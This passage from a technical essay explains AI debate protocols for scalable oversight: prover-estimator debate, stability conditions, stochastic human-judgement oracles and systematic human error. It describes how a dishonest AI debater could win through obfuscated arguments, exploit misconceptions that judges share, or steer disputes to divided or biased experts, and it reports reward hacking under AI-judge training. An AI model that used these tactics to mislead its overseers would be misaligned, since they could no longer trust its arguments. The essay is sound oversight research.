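3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *w* subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Another random draw picks one combination, and the rules work out whether the current claim would be true in that case.
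5. If Alice said "too low", she gets the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gets the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing. This rewards her for spotting that Bob's new numbers don't fit his old one.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 3 to 5 on it until they reach a claim that a human can judge. The human's verdict then takes the place of the random draw in step 5.

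Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ (rho) each round, so that Bob loses more by being caught at the end than he gained by lying earlier.

Suppose Alice truthfully says that a drug works and supports this with three studies, any two of which would be enough. A human can judge whether a study is sound. If ρ is 1.5, the opening reward is 1/1.5², or about 0.444. The consistency reward in the middle has a weight of 1/1.5, and the human check has a weight of 1.

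| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Consistency reward | Human check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: 1. Each study sound: 1 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| Drug works: 0.4. Each study sound: 1 | 0.178 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.578 |
| Drug works: 0.4. Each study sound: 0.6 | 0.178 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.578 |

(The figures are averages over the random draws. In the last row, Bob says that all three studies are sound with probability 0.4, and that otherwise two of them, chosen at random, are unsound.) Bob loses less on the opening reward by understating the drug's chances, but he then has to either contradict himself or lie about the individual studies too, where the human catches him. Either way, he loses 0.133 more than if he had been honest.

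Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument for a false conclusion. The argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and neither she nor Bob knows which one is wrong. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0. He says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each step a probability of 0.99. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice can't gain by pointing out an inconsistency. She can pick a step and say that 0.99 is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false. Her average gain is therefore zero, although the same argument would have beaten an opponent in ordinary debate.

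### Arguments that survive small errors

Bob can give the same numbers when the 100-step argument is true. His estimates are still consistent with each other, and the human finds that any step Alice picks is correct, so Bob loses 0.01. If he were honest, he would give up the opening reward of 0.444, so he lies, and Alice gets almost nothing for a correct argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument meets a condition they call **ρ-stability**. The argument is ρ-stable if randomly changing the true answers to its subclaims, each with probability at most ε, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, however the changes are coordinated. This must hold for every claim Alice might split during the debate.

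| Argument | Cheapest way to overturn it | How often each subclaim changes | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound studies, two are enough | Change a random two of the three | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Twelve studies, eight favourable, claim that most are | Change a random two of the eight | 1/4 | 4 |
| 100 steps, all must be right | Change a random one of the 100 | 1/100 | 100 |

The protocol could handle the 100-step argument by setting ρ to 100. The opening reward would then be 1/10,000, small enough that Bob would rather lose that than lose 0.01 by lying. But an honest Alice would be guaranteed only 1/10,000 more than a dishonest one, which is a poorer training signal than the judge could get by checking one random step. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help. Each claim then depends on two halves that must both be right, so ρ is 2, and over log₂ *T* rounds the factors of 2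 multiply to *T*.

Their main theorem has two parts. In both, *d* is the number of rounds in which Alice splits a claim.

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. (Alice may fail to meet these conditions on a small fraction of questions, and the guarantee then lapses for those questions.)
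- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to at most *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *p* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η (eta) is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and obfuscated.

In the drug example, Alice earns at least 0.444 per debate if she is always right, and at most 0.356 plus the margin if she is right 80 per cent of the time. So telling the truth earns her more if she has stable arguments. If she doesn't, the protocol rejects some true claims but still doesn't reward false ones. The guarantee against lying holds only on average over questions. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. Three of the authors found the error and replaced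 the definition.

Bob can compete with Alice because the proof uses her to construct him. He starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test that uses Alice's judgement can distinguish his probabilities from the truth on average, he adjusts them in the direction the test indicates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he runs out of useful adjustments fairly soon. By then, his probabilities account for anything Alice could have used against him.

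This proves that a good Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find him. Each adjustment in the proof requires the true answers, which nobody has, so training has to find Bob some other way. His size also includes a factor of 2^(3*w*), where *w* is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. This is awkward because the redundant evidence that makes an argument stable also adds subclaims. Bob must also be able to use whatever Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes the two are similar systems, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against.

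### Which arguments the condition leaves out

Mathematical proofs fail the stability condition unless someone can find a redundant version, and so does the 100-passage contract. Barnes said in the same discussion that the protocol doesn't solve the problem in the examples she and Christiano gave, because it excludes any argument in which every step has to be right. She found the paper's title somewhat misleading for this reason, though she admired the technical work.

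Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. This is a good reply for a scientific question with a large literature, but it doesn't help with a contract. They suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the vaguer ones. It is unknown whether most important questions fit clearly into one group or the other.

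In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that a stable argument is always possible given enough independent pieces of evidence, using a majority-vote construction that goes back to John von Neumann. But it is difficult to know whether the evidence is independent. For example, three studies of a drug may share a faulty instrument, and it isn't clear that a human judge would notice.

Barnes sees some reasons for hope. Her recipe may not work for every false claim, given what real debaters know. The honest physicists in her experiments may also have argued badly, and could perhaps have used more independent lines of evidence. A future protocol might even accept some long, fragile arguments by establishing that the debaters would have found a mistake if there had been one. Debaters would find a mistake in the proof about primes, because they understand enough mathematics to see quickly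 whether a lemma is right, but they wouldn't find one in the search for factors. Nobody has yet shown how a judge could verify that the debaters would have found a mistake.

### Do trained models make such arguments?

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two language models to play prover-estimator debate. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards. The questions came from QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger commercial models stood in for the human at the end of each debate. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, for up to 100 batches.

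Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour barely changed during training. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to process 120 batches. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned probabilities close to 50 per cent to nearly everything.

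Guan and Hou think the failure is structural and shows that good incentives at equilibrium needn't lead ordinary training towards that equilibrium. They may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for this because the models couldn't split a claim into relevant parts. The estimator also learned to match the stand-in judge's verdicts instead of maximizing the protocol's payoffs, so the experiment didn't quite test the game in the theorem. Guan and Hou acknowledge that it provides little evidence about obfuscation, because the debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws.

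*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger-scale experiment that trained models on mathematics problems with another language model as judge. When a single model was trained for the judge's approval, the approval kept rising while the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate each other reduced this effect. But we can't tell from the accuracy of final answers how often the transcript contained a false step that the opponent failed to find, which is what *q* measures.

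A short search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measures *q* for trained debaters facing arguments built to hide a mistake. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see datasets designed for it. Many of the early experiments used QuALITY and let the judge see only short verified quotations from the passage. A debater there can refute a lie by quoting the right sentence, so the dispute is over a fact and obfuscation is unlikely to arise.

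A direct test would give debaters long arguments with one false step, tell them that the conclusion is false, and count how often they name the step. The people or models that wrote the arguments shouldn't know where the mistake is either. Barnes wants experiments to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. The table of detection rates supports her. In a test with 100-step arguments, an opponent who finds the mistake 30 per cent of the time would do far better than random guessing, but the judge still couldn't trust an argument just because that opponent found no mistake in it.

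### A safety case that depends on the answer

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI system trained by debate. Its second step is to fine-tune a language model in a debate game in which honesty is the equilibrium strategy for both sides, in the hope that training brings the model close to the equilibrium and so close to honesty.

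Obfuscated arguments threaten this step. In earlier protocols, a dishonest debater could use them to force a draw, so the game wouldn't reliably reward honesty even if training worked perfectly. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to turn that draw into a loss, although it says other protocols could do the same. Prover-estimator debate was still unpublished when the sketch appeared, and its main theorem later needed the correction to the definition of stability.

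The corrected theorem supports the sketch's claim about equilibrium, provided the model has stable arguments for its true answers. It gives much less assurance that training reaches that equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff, which should reach a known threshold if she is answering correctly and fall short if she isn't. But if Bob hasn't learned to estimate well, Alice could reach the threshold with false answers, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for every update to Alice.

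## How much human judgement does one disputed step need?

Even if an opponent finds the false step, the judge still has to decide that it is false, and people often disagree about that. Suppose the dispute over the 100-passage contract is about one passage. The judge inspects a single step, but he has to read a passage number and the passage. If experts disagree about whether the passage is acceptable, he may also have to ask many of them. So "checking one step" involves three separate quantities: the number of steps he inspects, the amount of the debate he reads, and the number of human verdicts he collects.

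Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 persuasion model leaves out the third cost. The listener can check one fact, and the check always reveals its exact value. The debate theorems for a deterministic oracle similarly assume that one answer from one person settles the dispute.

### Stating a probability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption in Theorem 6.2, where the human-judgement oracle answers at random. If 75 per cent of experts would accept a passage, each query about it returns yes with probability 0.75, independently of earlier answers. The computation's output is then random too. A claim counts as true if the computation would output yes more than two thirds of the time, and false if it would do so less than one third of the time.

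Alice defends the claim and Bob disputes it. They go through the computation one step at a time.

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is a yes, given the earlier entries that it depends on.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is above 1.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the next entry is a yes. Otherwise it is a no.
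4. Bob can stop the debate at this point, and should do so if Alice's probability is clearly wrong.
5. If he stops it, the judge collects many verdicts on that step. He rejects the claim if the share of yes verdicts is too far from Alice's probability, and accepts it otherwise. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides.

Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75 and the copies supply 0.70 and 0.55. The copies' numbers add up to 1.25, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.25. This is below 0.75, so the entry is a yes. Drawing the number jointly prevents a debater who simulates the weather from picking convenient random fluctuations. If either copy's number is truly random and that copy hasn't seen the other number, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

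A dishonest Bob might want to stop the debate whenever a draw goes against him, but if Alice's probability was accurate, she wins at least 98 per cent of the debates he stops.

In the caffeine research plan example, Alice leaves out a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob stops the debate, and the judge asks human raters whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if about three quarters of them say yes. If all of them say yes, she loses because she misstated how people would judge the study, even though they agree with her decision to leave it out.

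### Why small errors must not add up

No sample measures a probability exactly, so Alice can misstate each probability slightly without getting caught. Suppose she claims that the contract would pass if one expert read each of its 100 passages and every expert had to approve. Each passage really has a 0.989 chance of approval, so the chance that all 100 pass is 0.989¹⁰⁰, or about 0.33, and her claim is false. If she states 0.996 for each passage instead, the chance rises to about 0.67, which is high enough for her claim to count as true, even though each number she states is off by only 0.007.

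Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ***K*-Lipschitz**. Let *M* be the computation, *O* the real oracle and *O*′ any other oracle. For every input, the probability that *M* outputs yes must satisfy

|P(*M* says yes using *O*) − P(*M* says yes using *O*′)| < *K* × max |P(*O* says yes to *z*) − P(*O*′ says yes to *z*)|,

where the maximum is over all questions *z*. If no answer's probability changes by more than 0.001, for instance, the final probability changes by less than 0.001*K*.

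The smallest workable *K* varies enormously between computations. These values follow from the definition.

| Computation | Approximate *K* |
|---|---|
| Ask one expert about one passage chosen at random | 1 |
| Majority of a million answers, each a yes with probability 0.7 | 5 |
| All 100 passages must pass, each with probability 0.989 | 61 |
| Majority of a million answers, each a yes with probability 0.5 | 800 |

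Under Theorem 6.2, the number of human verdicts grows as *K*². The honest debaters need time O(*K*²*T* log *T*), and the judge needs O(*K*² + *l* log *T*), where *l* is the length of a question. Every computation of *T* steps satisfies the condition for some *K* proportional to *T*, but the theorem saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. The evenly split vote in the last row just fails this test, because 800² is 640,000, not much less than the million answers needed without a debate. Robust computation and prover-estimator debate suit lopsided votes better than long chains of necessary steps for a similar reason.

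This problem also arises with facts if the check is inexact. Suppose eight parcels weigh 96 grams in total and a seller claims that they weigh at least 100. If the buyer's scale is accurate only to within half a gram, the seller can overstate each parcel's weight by half a gram to reach 100, and weighing any one parcel will not prove her wrong.

### Twenty million verdicts

The proof of Theorem 6.2 gives an explicit sample size. It sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. When Bob stops the debate, the judge collects *r* = 192*d*² ln 100 verdicts and rejects the claim if the share of yes verdicts differs from Alice's probability by 1/(4*d*) or more. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150, so the judge needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million, verdicts on a single step.

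This number is a constant from a proof, not a recommended setting. The proof limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 2/5 by adding four terms. The computation may output yes with probability 1/3, Alice's undetected shading adds 1/150, and unlucky samples add 1/25 and 1/50. Setting *d* to 30 raises the shading term to 1/30 and leaves the others unchanged. The judge then accepts true claims with probability at least 0.61 and false ones with probability at most 0.43, and *r* falls to about 800,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in a Lean project called *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*. That version takes its random numbers from an outside source and uses different constants, which they tell readers to trust over those in the paper.

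Better statistics would help only up to a point. The table shows roughly how many verdicts the judge needs, if opinion is evenly split, to estimate a share to within a given margin 98 per cent of the time.

| Margin | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 135 |
| 5 percentage points | 540 |
| 1 percentage point | 13,500 |
| 1/12 of a percentage point (the proof's margin for *K* = 1) | 1.9 million |

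The proof's formula requires ten times as many verdicts as the last row, but the number is large mainly because the margin is tiny. The tiny margin also means that an honest debater can lose over a small error. If Alice states 0.75 and the true share is 0.76, the judge will almost certainly reject her claim. In the proof, an honest debater avoids this by simulating about 80 million human answers for each step of a million-step computation. This takes no human time, but the debater must simulate people almost perfectly.

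If the judge only needs to know which answer most people favour, he needs far fewer verdicts. When 80 per cent of experts agree, the majority of a random panel of 11 is wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. When 51 per cent agree, he needs about 13,500 experts for the same error rate, so a debater with a bad case would try to steer the dispute to a passage that divides them. If the oracle stands for a fixed panel of, say, 500 people who don't change their minds, the judge can ask all 500 and get the exact share.

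### How much of the debate the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a different measure, **debate query complexity**. It is the fewest bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict when the debater who is right plays well.

They also prove the converse of the earlier result that O(log *n*) bits are enough for any problem a debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle, where *n* is the length of the question. A judge who reads at most *a* log₂ *n* bits can look at no more than about *n*ᵃ different places across all possible debates. The debaters can skip any round that he would never look at, so the debate needs only polynomially many rounds, and a table of polynomial size can tell him what to read next after every possible sequence of bits. (Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly,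 which lets the judge use a reference table that depends only on the length of the question.)

Letting the judge choose at random what to read barely lowers the minimum of log₂ *n* bits he must read when every bit of the question matters. For each bit, there are two versions of the question that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. If each debater plays as if the version that favours them were the real one, the transcript is the same for both versions, so a judge who doesn't read that bit must give both the same verdict and get one wrong. Under any fixed plan, a judge who reads fewer than log₂ *n* − 3 bits can reach less than an eighth of the question's bits, so he errs at least 7/16 of the time on average over these pairs. To keep his error to one third on a million-bit question, he must read at least 17 bits, compared with 20 if he may never err.

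This lower bound is consistent with the constant number of human verdicts in the earlier theorems. Most of the bits identify the disputed place, and once the judge has found it, he can settle a deterministic dispute by asking one person one question. In the bit-counting model, the judge settles each dispute with a simple logical rule instead of human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions to people would change the total.

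Counting only the bits that locate the dispute also understates how much the expert has to read. Twenty bits can pick out one passage among a million, but the expert then has to read the whole passage, and 300 words take up about 14,000 bits in ordinary computer text.

### When the opponent samples too

In those protocols, the opponent has to know where the mistake is. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues let him find it by sampling. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of finding a false one, without knowing anything about the papers. If she had listed only 50 papers, a single false entry could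 overturn the majority, and his chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50.

The protocol makes Alice avoid arguments of the second kind.

1. Alice splits her claim into *q* subclaims and says whether each is true. Everyone has agreed in advance on the rule that combines these answers, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of errors that could overturn her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is the **fractional block sensitivity** of the argument.
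3. If the sum exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to the weights, and they repeat the process on it. After *d* levels, a human judges the subclaim they have reached.

With 66 favourable papers, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. In general, if Alice's claim is false, her false answers form a set that could overturn it, so they have a weight of at least 1 out of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ at every level, and he catches her at the end with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer the subclaims and keep her argument within the limit. (The limit matches the stability condition of prover-estimator debate.)

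If every claim splits into 99 subclaims in this way and the debate has three levels, the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom level. One debate catches a false conclusion at least one time in 59, and 134 debates catch it at least 90 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues call the protocol **instance-optimal**, meaning that no other protocol can do substantially better on the particular argument under debate, not just on a specially constructed hard case. If a checker makes *m* queries to the oracle and the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, someone could change the oracle's answers so that the conclusion flips but the checker's chance of accepting shifts by at most *m*/ρ*ᵈ*. In the example, a checker who wants to be right 90 per cent of the time needs at least 47 queries. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different and that the checker can learn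 about human judgement only by querying the oracle.

Li and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, so their lower bound counts both the answers that Bob predicts for himself and those that people supply. It therefore does not show that people must answer 47 questions. They point out that the doubly-efficient protocol would need only one query from the judge here, but Bob would first have to work through all 970,299 claims. If Bob can predict human verdicts, he could also run the 134 debates against copies of Alice and show a person only a claim that he expects to fail. This would work if the rules required Alice to stand by what her copies said.

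Their oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so one verdict per debate is enough. If 80 per cent of experts agree on each claim, the judge could ask 11 experts and take the majority view. He would then need about 1,500 verdicts for 134 debates, unless Bob did the searching.

### When most people are wrong

Extra verdicts reduce random error, but they don't correct a shared mistake. Suppose 70 per cent of experts would approve a passage because they have misunderstood the law. Alice states 0.7, Bob stops the debate, and 20 million verdicts confirm her number. Theorem 6.2 still holds, because it defines the right answer by what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that random answers capture only part of human fallibility, and they leave open whether debate can work if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

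Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation makes this problem worse for AI systems that do safety research, because the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training debaters to win would plausibly have the same effect, because debaters who learn which misconceptions judges share would have a strong incentive to use them.

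Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes the weaker assumption that people may be wrong on a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. His protocol lets Bob choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument survives every such set of errors.

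Suppose Bob can overturn the verdicts on at most 1 per cent of the questions that come up in the debate. If 70 of 100 customer reviews are favourable, Alice's claim that most reviews are favourable is safe, because Bob can overturn only one verdict. But her claim that all 100 passages of a contract are acceptable always loses, even if the contract is flawless, because one overturned verdict is enough to defeat it.

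Deciding which questions the 1 per cent refers to is harder. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally meet from those that trained debaters end up asking. Suppose people get 10,000 out of a million everyday questions wrong. If debaters ask 100 strange questions, all 100 could be among those 10,000. To protect against this, the rules would have to let Bob replace all 100 answers, and then Alice could never win. Measuring the fraction over the debate's own questions avoids this problem, but the developer then has to assume that people are nearly always right about questions that debaters may have chosen to confuse them.

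Bob's set of questions could be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff whether to reject each answer. The developer resets Cliff after every question so that his choices can't depend on how the debate is going. The developer also tests him on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. But Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that.

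In the discussion under Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known correct answer. Irving replied that larger or more expert teams can sometimes supply better answers to compare with. A developer could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. The second method shows how much human error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, but not how often people are wrong.

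### A buyer with an unreliable test

Economists have also studied checks that can give the wrong result. In *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, Silva (2024) examines when a listener with such a check gains from also hearing the speaker, and finds that he often doesn't. Suppose a firm wants to promote able workers but can see only their sales, and better workers tend to sell more. The firm learns nothing by asking workers how good they are, because workers of every ability would give whichever answer held them to the easiest standard.

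Asking does help if good workers stand out in different ways. In one of Silva's examples, ability is the sum of technical and social skill, and the firm has a noisy measure of each. It can let workers choose between an assessment of both skills together and a demanding assessment of just one. Specialists choose the assessment that suits them, and the firm promotes more specialists without promoting more of the workers it doesn't want.

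Silva also considers a buyer whose test sometimes gives the wrong quality. Suppose, for example, that a used laptop is equally likely to be worth £40 less, £10 more or £20 more than its price. The test gives the correct value 46 per cent of the time and each wrong value 27 per cent. Without hearing from the seller, the buyer's best strategy is to buy only when the test shows £20 more, which gains him an average of 37 pence per laptop offered.

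The buyer can do better by asking the seller to state the value first, and buying only if she claims +£10 or +£20 and the test result matches her claim. A truthful seller with a good laptop then makes a sale 46 per cent of the time, and exaggerating would cut her chance to 27 per cent. A seller with a bad laptop succeeds 27 per cent of the time whichever lie she tells. The buyer's average gain rises to £1. He doesn't have to commit to the rule if sellers of bad laptops claim +£20 about 60 per cent of the time and +£10 otherwise.

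The test is as unreliable as before, but the seller's claim fixes in advance which result will count in her favour. Alice's stated probability serves the same purpose in the stochastic debate protocol. Without it, the judge would learn that 75 per cent of raters found a flaw in the study, but he couldn't tell whether Alice had reported human opinion accurately.

Silva also describes a speaker who knows which of several referees can judge her most accurately. In the mechanism that is best for the listener, the speaker recommends that referee and the listener follows the referee's advice. Debate theory has no such choice, because its oracle makes all human verdicts on a question interchangeable. But some experts will understand a disputed passage much better than others, and the debaters may know who they are. An honest debater would want the judge to ask those experts, while a dishonest one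 would recommend people who share a misconception that helps its case.

With a perfect test, Silva's buyer could learn everything the seller knows, so he would not need her claim. But a debate judge needs the debaters no matter how many verdicts he can collect on one passage, because those verdicts give him no information about the other 99 passages.
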